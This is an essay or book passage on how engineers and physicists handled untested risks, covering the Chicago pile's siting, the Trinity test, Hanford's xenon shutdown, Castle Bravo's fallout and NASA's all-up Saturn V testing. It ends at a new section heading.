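Compton had planned to put the pile in the Argonne Forest, nearly 30 miles southwest of Chicago (Argonne National Laboratory, *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy*). The S-1 Executive Committee, the scientific committee that oversaw the work for the government, had judged this site safer than the campus (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). But by late October the construction workers there were on strike, and the site would not be ready until the end of the year. Fermi suggested to Compton that he could run the experiment safely under the university's stadium (University of Chicago).

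Compton went ahead without telling the committee or General Groves. According to Atomic Archive, once they found out, Fermi's calculations were their main reassurance against a runaway reaction. When someone asked Fermi what he would do if anything went wrong, he said, "I will walk away – leisurely," a remark the museum takes from the historian Richard Rhodes.

This dealt well with the danger the physicists knew how to calculate, and the pile behaved as Fermi said it would. It dealt less well with the possibility that the calculations had left something out, which a remote site would have guarded against. The crews took about two weeks to build the pile at the stadium, so if they had started in the forest at the end of December, they would probably have finished only about six weeks later than they did. The people living nearby had no say in the choice, and according to WBEZ's *Did City Officials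 Know About The Manhattan Project's Work In Chicago?*, even the university's president was not entirely aware of the work. In February 1943 Groves ordered the pile moved to the Argonne site, where the builders put a five-foot concrete shield around it.

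## Testing the parts when the whole has never been tried: the Trinity test

Fermi's group could approach a chain reaction one layer at a time and stop whenever they liked. The scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bombs, could not start with a tiny nuclear explosion and work up, because a bomb with too little nuclear material doesn't produce one. They had to judge the whole bomb from theory and from tests of its parts. They decided that one of their two designs could be used in war without a full test, but that the other needed one first.

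### The bomb that nobody tested

The gun design fires one piece of uranium at another so that together they can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The implosion design uses ordinary explosives to squeeze a plutonium core until it can do the same. According to *The Trinity test* (Grant, 2020), the scientists were so certain the gun design would work that they thought a full-scale test unnecessary, but they were not quite as confident in implosion.

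Engineers could test most of the gun separately. Firing a projectile down a barrel was familiar work, and they could repeat it with harmless metal in place of the bomb's uranium. *The Trinity Test*, a draft history for the CDC, describes the uranium gun as "thoroughly proved in principle" by August 1944. The laboratory had also wanted a plutonium gun, but it dropped that project and turned its main effort to implosion.

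The nuclear half of the problem needed its own evidence, because a bomb has to go past prompt critical and Fermi's pile had stayed well below it. In January 1945 a Los Alamos group deliberately went past that point in an experiment they nicknamed the dragon. They dropped a slug of a uranium compound through a nearly critical assembly of the same material, so that for an instant prompt neutrons alone could sustain the reaction. Beforehand they checked that the slug would not swell and stick partway. The power reached 20 million watts. According to *Weapon Physics Division*, part of the laboratory's official wartime history, this was the first controlled reaction of its kind and gave direct evidence of an explosive chain reaction.

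Theory and partial tests therefore covered both halves of the gun bomb, and putting them together involved little that was new. With implosion, the main unknown was how the explosives and the metal would behave together. Oppenheimer later said that this belonged to a branch of physics nobody knew very well. Bainbridge (1976) directed the test and wrote his report, *Trinity*, soon after the explosion. He explains that most of the laboratory's leaders considered a test essential because of the "enormous step" from experiments and theory to a working weapon. He adds that a dud over enemy territory would have lost the advantage of surprise and might have given the enemy a large amount of recoverable plutonium.

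A dud uranium gun bomb would also have given away the secret and the material, so the decision not to test it rested heavily on confidence that it would work. Enriched uranium was also scarce. A test would have used up the one uranium bomb the laboratory could expect in the summer of 1945, and late that year the factories were making only about half a bomb's worth of enriched uranium a month, compared with about three bombs' worth of plutonium.

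Even after the implosion device worked, the scientists still trusted the gun design more. In a letter of 23 July 1945, a week after Trinity, Oppenheimer estimated a 12% chance that the first plutonium bomb used in combat would perform below its best, including a 2% chance that it would yield less than 1,000 tons of TNT. He thought the chance that the untested gun bomb would underperform was small enough to ignore. The gun bomb exploded over Hiroshima two weeks later. One success cannot show that the risk was as small as he believed, but he had good reasons to trust the gun design more.

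### Implosion without a nuclear explosion

The laboratory tested implosion by firing explosives around harmless metal and trying to record what happened in a few millionths of a second. It took hundreds of experiments to reach a promising arrangement, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. From August 1944, a new division developed several ways of observing the trials. Some groups sent X-rays or other penetrating radiation through the moving metal. Another group detected its motion magnetically, and another recorded when it touched a set of wires.

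Each method had its own weaknesses, so the groups could use one to check another. Early results from the betatron, a machine that produces high-energy X-rays, showed roughly as much compression as theory predicted but were unexpectedly irregular. The irregularity could have come from the instrument or from the implosions. Magnetic measurements from the same trials suggested that the explosive itself was varying. By June 1945 the scatter was small enough for the theorists to correct some of the constants in their calculations, which they could hardly have done without knowing its source.

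These trials had gaps that repetition could not close. *Weapon Physics Division* admits that proof of one small component "could not be complete", because only the bomb itself could reproduce the conditions in which the component had to work. Most of the methods also worked only on smaller or incomplete assemblies. The laboratory could apply only the magnetic method to a complete assembly at full scale. It could not use that method at Trinity, because the device had to have the same type of metal case as the combat bomb, and the case would have blocked the readings.

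### The last trial

Two days before Trinity, a team under the physicist Edward Creutz fired a full-scale copy of the device, without plutonium, in a canyon near Los Alamos. The data first seemed to show that the implosion would be too slow for a full nuclear explosion. According to the National Park Service's *Battleship Bunker*, the news turned apprehension at the test site into gloom. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, worked on the data overnight and told Oppenheimer that the team had misinterpreted them.

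The accounts differ on what Bethe found. In Grant's version, Bethe recalculated the data and concluded that the force would be adequate. George Kistiakowsky, the chemist who ran the explosives work, remembered a more limited finding: because of the way the instruments were set up, even a perfect implosion would have produced the same records. If Kistiakowsky was right, the trial could not distinguish success from failure, so it supported neither Bethe's optimism nor the gloom.

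How much a bad reading should lower confidence in the device depends on how much more likely that reading is from a faulty implosion than from a good one, however alarming it looks. Suppose, using numbers chosen only for illustration, that before the trial someone gives the device an 80% chance of working, or odds of 4 to 1. If a bad reading is nine times as likely from a faulty implosion as from a good one, the odds after a bad reading fall to 4 to 9, a chance of about 31%. If the reading is equally likely from either, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

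If the team had calculated in advance the record that a perfect implosion would leave, they would have known that the trial was useless as designed and might have had time to change it. They also relied largely on the magnetic method, because there were few alternatives at full scale. In the smaller trials, they could often use a second instrument to settle such doubts.

Explaining away bad results just before a deadline is risky. Bethe had good reason to want this one to be wrong, and a reassuring result from the same faulty set-up might well have received less scrutiny. But his argument was about how the apparatus worked, so his colleagues could check it without sharing his hopes. It also left intact the evidence from the earlier trials, most of which did not depend on the misread measurement. Without that evidence, they would have had little more than optimism to justify proceeding after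 they discarded the last trial.

### A rehearsal with 100 tons of explosive

The Trinity crew used the conventional explosion of 7 May 1945 to calibrate their blast instruments and to practise running a large experiment in the desert. Hardly anyone had measured the blast from more than a few tons of explosive, and the available tables relied on charges of 66 pounds. The planners chose the height of the stack with a scaling rule. The distance at which a blast has a given strength grows with the cube root of the energy released, so an explosion of *W* tons at height *h* resembles a smaller one of *w* tons at height

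*h* × (*w*/*W*)^(1/3).

The bomb was to go off at the top of a 100-foot tower, and the planners expected a yield of 4,000 to 5,000 tons of TNT. They put the centre of the 100-ton stack of explosives 28 feet up, which by the scaling rule corresponds to about 4,600 tons at 100 feet.

A similar extrapolation failed for the radioactivity left in the soil. The tubes in the stack held a radioactive solution made from a reactor fuel slug, to show where the bomb's radioactive products would go. Scaling up from smaller shots would have predicted that 10% of the radioactivity would stay in the soil within 300 feet, but only about 2% did, because the larger explosion had a stronger updraft that the simple rule left out. The team needed this result to plan how to protect people and how to measure the bomb's efficiency.

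Many of the other failures had ordinary causes. The crew put out 47 flash bombs to show the arrival of the blast, but only two went off because there weren't enough batteries. Two aerial cameras took no pictures because nobody pushed the buttons. Electrical interference between circuits spoiled several records. The observation plane had to drop its three parachute instruments together because the release mechanism failed. Dust and poor roads wore out the vehicles, and guards following a strict list held up specialists who urgently needed to move between shelters.

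A few days later, Bainbridge called a meeting to hear complaints. The organisers then paved about 20 miles of road, brought in more vehicles, telephones and mechanics, and relaxed the guarding rules. They also agreed on a date after which nobody could bring new apparatus into the test area, to leave time for rehearsals. Scientists kept proposing experiments, and Seyl's *The greatest unknown was how much energy would be released* describes a committee that sorted them into essential, desirable and unnecessary. The crew held four full rehearsals between 11 and 14 July.

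Bainbridge gave the May explosion much of the credit for the high proportion of successful measurements in July. The rehearsal could not reveal the problems that radiation would cause, though, because its radioactive solution was far too weak to produce them. Nine of the eleven quartz blast gauges gave a record in May, but none did at Trinity, where radiation from the explosion threw their traces off the scale. Gamma rays also fogged the records of how simultaneously the detonators had fired.

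The only problem in the final assembly also came from something the practice runs had lacked, the heat that real plutonium gives off. This heat and the desert's had expanded one section just enough that it would not slide into another, which had cooled overnight in the mountains at Los Alamos. The crew let the two sections touch for a minute or two until their temperatures evened out, and then they fit together.

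### Jumbo

The largest object at the site was Jumbo, a 214-ton steel vessel meant to save the plutonium if the test failed. It was big enough to hold the device and strong enough to contain the blast from its conventional explosives.

The vessel was hard to engineer. Early test vessels could contain the blast from only about half as much explosive as theory predicted, so the engineers analysed the stresses again and proved a new design with scale models. Others looked for cheaper ways to catch the plutonium. Burying the device would have taken 15,000 pounds of sand for each pound of explosive. A tank would have needed only 50 to 100 pounds of water per pound of explosive but, like every other method, it would have interfered with the measurements.

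Bainbridge's group dropped these schemes in March 1945, partly because the supply of plutonium and confidence in the device had both grown. The strongest objection was that Jumbo would spoil the test if the bomb worked. An explosion above about 500 tons would have vaporised the steel, affecting the blast in ways that would have been hard to disentangle. One between 100 and 300 tons would have thrown fragments at the instruments and perhaps at people. Plutonium scattered through the condensed steam inside Jumbo could also have started an uncontrolled chain reaction without a neutron absorber.

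Firing inside Jumbo and firing in the open needed different layouts, and Bainbridge judged that preparing for both would leave neither ready on time. He had to choose between limiting the loss from a failure and learning as much as possible from a success. Leaving Jumbo out was sensible once the laboratory could accept losing the plutonium. It would have been much harder to justify a year earlier, when the supply was tiny and many people thought a complete failure quite likely.

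Workers set Jumbo up a few hundred yards from the bomb anyway. The explosion destroyed the steel tower around it but left the vessel unharmed.

### Forecasts and measurements

In September 1944 the planners prepared for a yield of between 200 and 10,000 tons of TNT. By 10 July 1945, after ten more months of work, they had widened the range to between 100 and 10,000 tons, with 4,000 the most probable figure.

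The staff's personal guesses were even more scattered, running from under 1,000 tons to 45,000, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Nuclear Museum's *Enormous Uncertainties* records Kistiakowsky's prediction that the device would work but with a small yield. The physicist I. I. Rabi won the staff betting pool with 18,000 tons, but according to the laboratory he had arrived late and bought the last number available, so his win is little evidence of forecasting skill.

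Fermi made the first measurement of the yield in a few seconds by dropping small pieces of paper as the blast wave passed. From their movement, he estimated about 10,000 tons. Katz (2021), in *Fermi at Trinity*, notes that this is about half the accepted value, which includes radiation that does not contribute to the blast. Fermi's estimate was enough to establish that there had been a large nuclear explosion. The instruments gave a wide range of values.

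| Forecast or measurement | Yield (tons of TNT) |
|---|---|
| Official forecast, September 1944 | 200 to 10,000 |
| Official forecast, 10 July 1945 | 100 to 10,000; most probably 4,000 |
| Ground motion close to the site | 7,000 |
| Foil gauges for peak blast pressure | 9,900 ± 1,000 |
| Seismographs | about 15,000 |
| High-speed film of the expanding shock wave | 19,000 |
| Chemical analysis of the debris, 1945 | 18,600 |
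| Official value from 1963 | 21,000 |
| Reassessment of 2021 | 24,800 ± 2,000 |

The chemists had tried to find what fraction of the plutonium had split. If a sample of debris contains the products of *F* fissions and *P* leftover plutonium atoms, that fraction is *F*/(*F* + *P*), provided both are present in their true proportions. Different materials condense out of a fireball at different times, so samples varied by about 20%. The most useful fission products decayed within months, so nobody could measure them again. The 1963 revision used data from two bombs of similar design tested at Bikini atoll in 1946.

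Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, avoided this problem by measuring molybdenum in trinitite, the glass that the explosion's heat made from desert sand. Radioactive zirconium from the explosion condensed much as plutonium did, then decayed into stable molybdenum that stayed in the glass. This shifted the natural mixture of molybdenum isotopes by a few hundredths of a percent, which modern instruments can detect. From thirteen samples, the team calculated a yield of 24.8 ± 2 kilotons and proposed it as the new official figure.

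The yield may not be fully settled. In *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026) calculated only 9.1 ± 4.5 kilotons from four samples. They used caesium, which Selby and colleagues had already criticised as a guide because it does not condense with plutonium and its amount varies widely from sample to sample. Norman's team compare their figure with the energy from the plutonium core alone and do not claim that it replaces the established total. The 2021 value is better supported because it used more samples and an element better matched to plutonium.

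### How well Trinity worked

The Trinity device exploded, so the test met the simplest standard of success, but the yield forecasts were far too low. The actual yield was about five times the most probable forecast by the 1963 estimate and six times by the 2021 estimate, and both estimates are more than twice the top of the official range. Bainbridge concluded that the earlier work had been "excellent in every respect" and had overlooked no vital factor. That is fair about whether the bomb would explode, but generous about how powerful the explosion would be. The theory was good enough to produce a working design well before it could predict how that design would perform.

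The error affected the blast planning less than these factors suggest. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of its energy, so six times the energy extends that distance only about 1.8 times. The organisers had also made the site safe for yields well above their forecast. The nearest inhabited ranch was 12 miles away, and they calculated that its windows would survive even if all the plutonium split.

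The device yielded more than twenty times the 1,000-ton minimum the project had asked for, an ample margin for a weapon. But one high yield did not show how often the design would fall short, and Oppenheimer's 12% estimate for the next bomb suggests that he still saw a real chance of a disappointing result.

Besides losing the plutonium, a failure would probably have contaminated part of the site and delayed a second test by several weeks, without ending the programme. It was therefore reasonable to test a device that many of its builders still doubted. Four men, including the meteorologist, all had to agree before the shot. They waited for a thunderstorm to pass and fired at about 5:30 in the morning.

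The safety margin was weakest against fallout. The organisers had chosen the height of the 100-foot tower partly to limit fallout, but Grant notes that it was too low for a 21-kiloton explosion, which spread a great deal of radioactive dust. They had also stationed 160 soldiers north of the site with enough vehicles to evacuate ranches and towns, but this protected people only if somebody measured the danger and gave the order in time. Nine years later, a much larger underestimate at the Castle Bravo test put far more people in the path of the fallout.

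## Leaving room for what the theory omits: Hanford and Castle Bravo

The Trinity planners knew they could not predict the yield well, so they made the site safe for explosions much larger than their forecast. It is harder to prepare for an effect that nobody has included in the calculation. American nuclear projects encountered two such effects within ten years. In September 1944 the first full-scale reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, shut itself down within a day of starting, and its operators used spare fuel channels to get it working. In March 1954 a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force, and fallout reached people whom the planners had not evacuated.

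### The reactor that stopped

Hanford's B reactor made plutonium, including the plutonium used at Trinity. The chemical company DuPont built it with graphite and natural uranium, as in Chicago Pile-1, and cooled it with river water. It was designed for 250 million watts, more than a million times the power of the Chicago pile, and there was no time to build another pilot plant first, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In the museum's *Norman Hilberry's Interview (1965)*, Hilberry, the man with the axe in Chicago, compared the step to going from a toy motor to a power station.

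Operators started the reactor around midnight on 26 September. It ran smoothly at first, then began to lose power. They compensated by pulling the control rods further out until none were left to pull, but by the next evening the reactor had shut down, according to the museum's *The Control Room*.

The physicist John Marshall came on shift just as the chain reaction stopped. In the museum's *John Marshall's Interview*, he says that he and the chief operator looked for a water leak, and then for air replacing the helium inside the reactor, which would have lowered *k* by about 1%. They found neither. Hilberry remembered that others suspected sabotage and took scrapings from the tubes to test for boron, a strong neutron absorber. During the night George Weil, who had moved the last rod in Chicago, had all the rods pulled out to measure how far below critical the reactor was. The reaction started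 again, continued for a while and stopped a second time.

The reactor's recovery was the best clue available. Whatever was absorbing the neutrons came and went over a period of hours, as a radioactive substance would, whereas boron stuck to a tube would have stayed there.

### Iodine and xenon

The process has four steps:

1. Out of every 100 fissions, about six produce iodine-135, which absorbs few neutrons.
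2. Half of the iodine decays into xenon-135 every 6.6 hours, so xenon builds up well after the reactor starts.
3. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons extremely well, which lowers *k*. Operators can make up for this by withdrawing control rods, but once the rods are all out, *k* falls below 1 and the reaction dies away.
4. The dead reactor makes no new iodine. The iodine already there goes on turning into xenon for some hours, but half of the xenon decays every 9 hours into a substance that absorbs very little. Eventually *k* rises above 1 and the reactor can start again.

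Physicists measure how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons by its cross-section, in units called barns. Dale Babcock, a DuPont chemist who worked on the reactor's physics, gives these figures in the museum's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*. The largest cross-section then known was about 50,000 barns. John Wheeler, a theoretical physicist whom the Chicago laboratory had assigned to DuPont, had calculated that a fission product would be harmless if its cross-section was below about 150,000 barns. Babcock put xenon-135's at about 3.5 million. Modern values are 2 to 3 million.

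Wheeler worked out the cause from the two delays. He explains in the museum's *John Wheeler's Interview (1965)* that the slow onset pointed to a harmless parent and the recovery to a poisonous daughter, both lasting for hours. He borrowed a chart of the known nuclei and looked for a pair that fitted. In *More detailed account of the Hanford problems*, he says that only iodine and xenon did. Babcock remembered three candidate pairs and three teams calculating how each would behave.

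Fermi then used the two lifetimes to calculate where the control rods should have been at each hour, and his curve matched the recorded positions. A leak or a deposit of boron would hardly have produced the same curve. Hilberry thought Fermi and Wheeler had reached the answer independently, but Leona Woods Marshall, another physicist who was there, credited Wheeler alone.

### Where the extra tubes came from

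To overcome the xenon, the operators needed more uranium in the reactor, and DuPont had left room for it. The original design, by a Chicago group under the physicist Eugene Wigner, had 1,500 fuel tubes, but DuPont built 2,004. The extra 504 are about a third of the original number and about a quarter of the final one, which is why the margin is one-third in some accounts and 25% in others.

The participants disagree about where both numbers came from. Bankoff (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, describes 1,500 tubes as roughly the calculated minimum for a chain reaction and credits the margin to Hood Worthington, the head of DuPont's design effort, who was following normal practice in chemical engineering. Alvin Weinberg, who had worked on the original design, replied that 1,500 was the number of tubes that 200 tons of uranium would fill, when uranium was very scarce. His account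 fits better with Hilberry's memory that the reactor first went critical with only 900 to 1,000 tubes loaded. Weinberg had also heard that Fermi was the first to suggest 2,004 and that George Graves, a DuPont engineer, made the decision.

Babcock's account is the most detailed. He and Wheeler had watched the reactor's small surplus of neutrons shrink as engineers made the safety rods larger, added holes for instruments and ended up with slightly more aluminium in the tubes than planned. Each change reduced the surplus a little, and as Babcock put it, "nothing ever happens favorably". By the time he took the problem to DuPont's manufacturing managers, on a Saturday afternoon, the shield blocks were nearly ready to ship, and only the factory could bore more holes in them. The managers were half convinced, and agreed after learning that the work would take about a week. Babcock was unpopular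 with their division for the next several weeks.

The sides were mixed in the dispute over the tubes, though people often tell it as a story of cautious engineers overruling overconfident physicists. Two physicists, Wheeler and perhaps Fermi, wanted the tubes, and the resistance Babcock describes came from inside DuPont. Physicists and engineers did clash over caution more generally. DuPont's engineers had a verse about Graves demanding "stuff to spare" because "the longhairs may have missed". Some scientists complained of DuPont's "excessive caution", according to Atomic Archive, and Weinberg writes that Wigner thought the company unnecessarily slow. Hilberry explained that the physicists were terrified of finishing a day too late in a race with Germany, and expected DuPont to lose a day here and there waiting for approved drawings.

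The sceptics had a reasonable case at the time. The extra tubes took about 50 more tons of uranium and a week in the middle of a war. Hilberry also recalled that early reactors almost always went critical at a smaller size than their designers had estimated, which suggested that the designers were already being too careful.

### What 504 tubes were worth

A xenon nucleus either decays or captures a neutron first. If captures happen *x* times as fast as decays, the share of xenon atoms that capture a neutron is *x*/(1 + *x*). A hundred fissions yield about 6.6 xenon atoms and 243 neutrons, so the share of all neutrons lost to xenon is

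6.6/243 × *x*/(1 + *x*), or about 2.7% × *x*/(1 + *x*).

The value of *x* rises with power because more neutrons pass through the reactor. At 250 megawatts, with about 250 tons of uranium, *x* is roughly 0.5. The figures below use this value and assume that the reactor has run long enough for the xenon to level off. They are approximate because they use the average neutron intensity, and the effect is stronger at the centre.

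| Power | Xenon atoms that capture a neutron | Neutrons lost to xenon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts | 2% | 0.05% |
| 50 megawatts | 9% | 0.25% |
| 100 megawatts | 17% | 0.45% |
| 250 megawatts | 33% | 0.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 2.7% |

Chicago Pile-1 could not have revealed the problem, because xenon matters only at high power. Even if the pile had run for days at 200 watts, xenon would have absorbed only about one neutron in ten million. The small trials had still been a good guide to whether a chain reaction would start.

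Babcock put the Hanford reactor's whole surplus at about 2%, and he remembered that the extra tubes added only about 0.1%. That small addition mattered against a loss of 0.9% because the rest of the surplus already had other uses. With 1,500 tubes, the reserve would have been 0.1% smaller, and three quarters of the fuel would have had to produce the same power. By the same calculation, the reactor could then have sustained about 160 megawatts.

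This agrees well with Babcock's guess of 100 to 200 megawatts. Roger Rohrbacher, who worked at the reactor, went further and said it probably would not have operated at all without the tubes, and Wheeler thought DuPont would have needed months to build another. Babcock's guess is more credible, because a reactor short of neutrons can still run at a lower power, where it makes less xenon. The tubes probably prevented a serious delay in the project's plutonium supply rather than the loss of the reactor. Operators loaded the tubes in stages, and the first finished fuel came out on Christmas Day 1944.

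### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb with a new solid fuel, lithium deuteride. About 40% of its lithium was the isotope lithium-6, and nearly all the rest was lithium-7. A neutron that splits lithium-6 produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily. The designers counted on this reaction and treated the lithium-7 as more or less inert in their calculation. But the very fast neutrons in the explosion also split lithium-7, which produced more tritium and released another neutron each time.

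The bomb's designers had predicted a yield of 5 or 6 megatons and got 15, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. Once they knew about lithium-7's effect, they could predict yields much better. Nuclear Weapon Archive records that a later bomb based on the same device was projected to yield 4 megatons and yielded 4.5 when tested.

Radioactive debris fell over 7,000 square miles, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The wind carried it to Rongelap, an atoll about a hundred miles east, and the Americans did not evacuate the people there until two days later. The National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout from American tests might account for 55% of all cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae, according to the National Security Archive. The Rongelap community went home in 1957 and left again in 1985 because the atoll was still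 contaminated.

The fallout also reached a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The museum places the boat inside the security zone, but most histories put it outside the area the Americans had declared dangerous.

The planners had based that zone on a yield of about five megatons, according to Warrior Maven's *Those Who Witnessed Castle Bravo Looked Into Armageddon*. The mistake would have been manageable for blast, because by the cube-root rule that the Trinity planners used, a blast with two and a half times the energy reaches only about 1.36 times as far. But the amount of radioactive debris grows roughly in proportion to the yield, and the wind can drop much of it as fallout in one direction. For the remaining tests in the series, the Americans enlarged the zone about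 eightfold, to a circle 850 miles across.

The unexpected yield from lithium-7 explains only part of the disaster. The planners also left too little margin for the wind. A 6-megaton explosion of the same kind would have made about two fifths as much debris, and the same wind would have carried much of it towards the same islands. The planners had stationed a radiation safety team on Rongerik, some 30 miles beyond Rongelap, but had not moved the Rongelap islanders beforehand.

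### Direction and amount

Engineers have some idea of how large a known uncertainty is. Wheeler's limit of 150,000 barns was three times the largest cross-section on record, a margin that seems comfortable if new nuclei resemble the known ones. Xenon's cross-section was more than twenty times the limit, so even quadrupling the safety factor would not have been enough.

The same thing happens with error bars. Suppose, for illustration, that the Bravo designers had forecast 6 megatons, plus or minus 1. The actual yield of 15 megatons would have missed the forecast by nine times the stated error. Bad luck within the theory would be the wrong explanation, because the stated error would have covered only the effects the designers had included.

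A reserve can still cover an omitted effect if it makes up losses in the quantity that matters, whatever their cause. Extra uranium offsets lost neutrons whether xenon, aluminium or impure graphite absorbed them. If the omitted effect had raised *k*, though, the extra fuel would have made things worse. The extra fuel also created a danger, because the 0.9% lost to xenon comes back when the xenon decays after a shutdown, and an excess of only about 0.65% makes a reactor prompt critical. The designers therefore needed a separate margin against *k* rising too high. They had 29 safety rods hanging above the reactor, which Babcock remembered falling about 30 feet in two or three seconds, and a boron solution in reserve that would probably have ruined the reactor for good.

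The Castle Bravo test at Bikini had a higher yield than predicted, which was a bonus for the weapon designers but endangered everyone downwind. The error was proportionally smaller than Trinity's, but Bravo was hundreds of times more powerful, so it produced much more fallout.

### Was Hanford luck?

Nobody had predicted xenon's cross-section, so the builders could not have chosen the 504 extra tubes to match it. Bankoff says the reactor levelled out with about 1,950 tubes in use, which left 54 spare. Hilberry called the reserve "just adequate". The builders were lucky in the sense that a slightly smaller margin, or a few more losses during construction, would have meant running below full power.

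The margin was deliberate, however. Wheeler had been writing memoranda about neutron-absorbing fission products since his time in Chicago, and Hilberry believed that Wheeler's constant worrying was why DuPont made the reactor so large. Graves kept a book of possible crises and checked every week what people were doing about each one. They expected the right kind of problem but misjudged its size. They also knew that they could not enlarge the reactor later and that surprises during construction nearly always meant losing neutrons, so they had good reason to build the reserve into the reactor's size.

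The error at Hanford also did little harm, because a reactor that runs out of neutrons stops, and its operators then have time to find out why and load more fuel. The error at Castle Bravo could not be corrected in time to protect the people on Rongelap, because nobody can reduce the yield of a bomb that is already exploding.

The builders could have relied less on luck if they had pressed harder for a partial test. Before the Hanford start-up, Wheeler and Babcock went to the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which ran at a few megawatts, to look for signs of a poison as it started and stopped. The effect there would have been small, but Leona Woods Marshall later said that the reactor had shown signs of irregular behaviour that might have been poisoning. The operators were embarrassed that they had not calibrated their instruments well enough to tell. Babcock had the authority to insist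 on better measurements, but he needed the operators' goodwill and let the matter drop. More than forty years later, he said he still didn't know whether he had been right to do so.

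## Flying everything at once: all-up testing of the Saturn V

In the autumn of 1963, NASA deliberately gave up a whole series of partial tests of the Saturn V. It had planned to launch the rocket first with only the bottom stage working, and to add working upper stages on later flights. Instead, it decided to fly the complete rocket from the first launch.

### One live stage at a time

Wernher von Braun, who ran NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, had worked on rockets since the early 1930s, and some of his senior staff had been with him nearly as long. They had fired dozens of V-2 missiles before the German army could use them, and had seen many early launches of the V-2's American successors fail. They had learned to change only one major thing between flights. If a rocket with one new stage fails, engineers know roughly where to look, and they lose no working upper stages because the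 stages above the new one are dummies.

When George Mueller took charge of NASA's crewed programme in September 1963, he inherited a flight plan that followed von Braun's method (Bilstein, 1980, *Stages to Saturn*). He replaced it within two months. In *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (Mueller, 1963), he told the directors of three NASA centres that the first Saturn V should have all its stages live and carry a complete spacecraft. He also required at least two successful flights before NASA put a crew on board.

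| | Earlier plan | Mueller's order, 31 October 1963 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight | March 1966, live first stage only | January 1967, complete rocket | 9 November 1967, complete rocket |
| Second flight | July 1966, live first and second stages | April 1967, complete rocket | 4 April 1968, complete rocket |
| First crew | After roughly six to ten flights | Officially on the seventh flight, but possibly on the third | Third flight, 21 December 1968 |

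The new schedule put the first launch ten months later than the old one, but Mueller expected to save time overall by making fewer flights. He saw no other way to land on the Moon before 1970. Eberhard Rees, von Braun's deputy, later pointed out that the old plan would also have required rebuilding the launch site for each version of the rocket.

Money mattered too. Mueller's order cites recent budget reviews, and the first Saturn V and its spacecraft eventually cost about $180 million. James Webb, the head of NASA, later attributed the change partly to pressure on President Johnson to cut spending. But Johnson took office three weeks after the order, so this pressure can only have helped keep the new plan in place.

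Mueller also wanted to minimise "dead-end testing", his term for tests of hardware that could not fly on a real mission without major changes. A Saturn V with dummy upper stages was a good example. Von Braun explains the problem with dummy stages in Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*. Water is much denser than liquid hydrogen, so a rocket carrying water as ballast would have been much shorter than the real one, and would have bent and vibrated differently in flight. The engineers could have filled the dummy tanks with liquid hydrogen instead, but then they might as well have flown live stages that burned it.

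### "So what?"

All-up testing came from missile programmes. Mueller had worked at Space Technology Laboratories, which helped the Air Force with its missiles. According to Bilstein, the Air Force had introduced all-up testing on the Titan II and was planning to use it on the Minuteman. The precedent was encouraging but imperfect, since the first attempt to launch a Minuteman from an underground silo, in August 1961, had ended in an explosion.

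Von Braun wrote that Mueller's proposal "sounded reckless", and his senior staff argued about it for days. Arthur Rudolph, who managed the Saturn V programme, once showed Mueller models of the rocket and a Minuteman missile, built to the same scale. When Rudolph explained how much simpler the solid-fuelled Minuteman was, Mueller replied, "So what?"

Rudolph's objection to the precedent was fair, because a solid-fuel missile needs no pumps or liquid-hydrogen tanks, but Mueller's case against dummy stages did not depend on that precedent. On 8 November von Braun wrote that there was no fundamental reason against flying all-up, though he wanted a fallback plan. He told Mueller that his team was solidly behind the idea, which Bilstein considers something of an exaggeration. Dieter Grau, who ran quality control at Marshall, remembered that neither Mueller nor his opponents could guarantee the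 outcome of an all-up flight.

### What two flights could prove

Walter Haeussermann, another of von Braun's engineers, asked how anyone could give odds for a stage that had never flown. Counting successful flights would not have given a useful answer under either plan.

Suppose a rocket has the same chance *R* of succeeding on every flight. The chance that it succeeds *n* times in a row is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times. Statisticians often ask how low *R* could be before such a record had only a 5% chance of happening. This value is the 95% lower bound on reliability:

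*R* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

For two flights it is the square root of 0.05, or about 22%, so a rocket that failed about 78% of the time would still have a one in twenty chance of meeting Mueller's minimum.

| Flights, all successful | 95% lower bound on reliability |
|---|---|
| 2 (Mueller's minimum before a crew) | 22% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 10 (von Braun's recollection of the earlier minimum) | 74% |
| 13 (every Saturn V that NASA launched) | 79% |
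| 299 | 99% |

NASA's reliability goal for the Saturn V was 99%. Showing this by flights alone would have taken about 300 launches without a failure, and NASA built only 15 of the rockets. Even ten clean flights would not have ruled out a one in four chance of failure, which nobody would have accepted for a crew. Von Braun's team therefore needed a reason for confidence beyond the flight record as much as Mueller did.

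They would also have learned less from flights with dummy stages. After two flights on the old plan, the first stage would have flown twice, the second once and the third not at all, whereas two successful all-up flights would test every stage twice.

The old plan limited what a single failure could destroy. If, for illustration, each stage had an 80% chance of working on its first flight, an all-up launch would have a 51% chance of success, and a failure in a lower stage would waste everything above it. A launch with only the first stage live would have an 80% chance. But each of the three stages has to fly for the first time eventually, so adding them one by one spreads the risk over several launches without making any stage more likely to work.

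Von Braun says that Marshall estimated the rocket's reliability by multiplying the reliabilities of its parts. He gives 0.9999998 as an example for one part. A rocket with about 50,000 essential parts that reliable would be 99% reliable. Nobody could establish such a figure by counting failures, since that would take about 15 million tests of one part without a failure. Marshall instead tested parts under conditions somewhat harsher than it expected in flight, and used duplicates where one part was not reliable enough.

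Multiplying the figures also assumes that parts fail independently and that the engineers have listed every condition that matters. Both faults that nearly ruined the second flight violated these assumptions.

### Bombs in the engine

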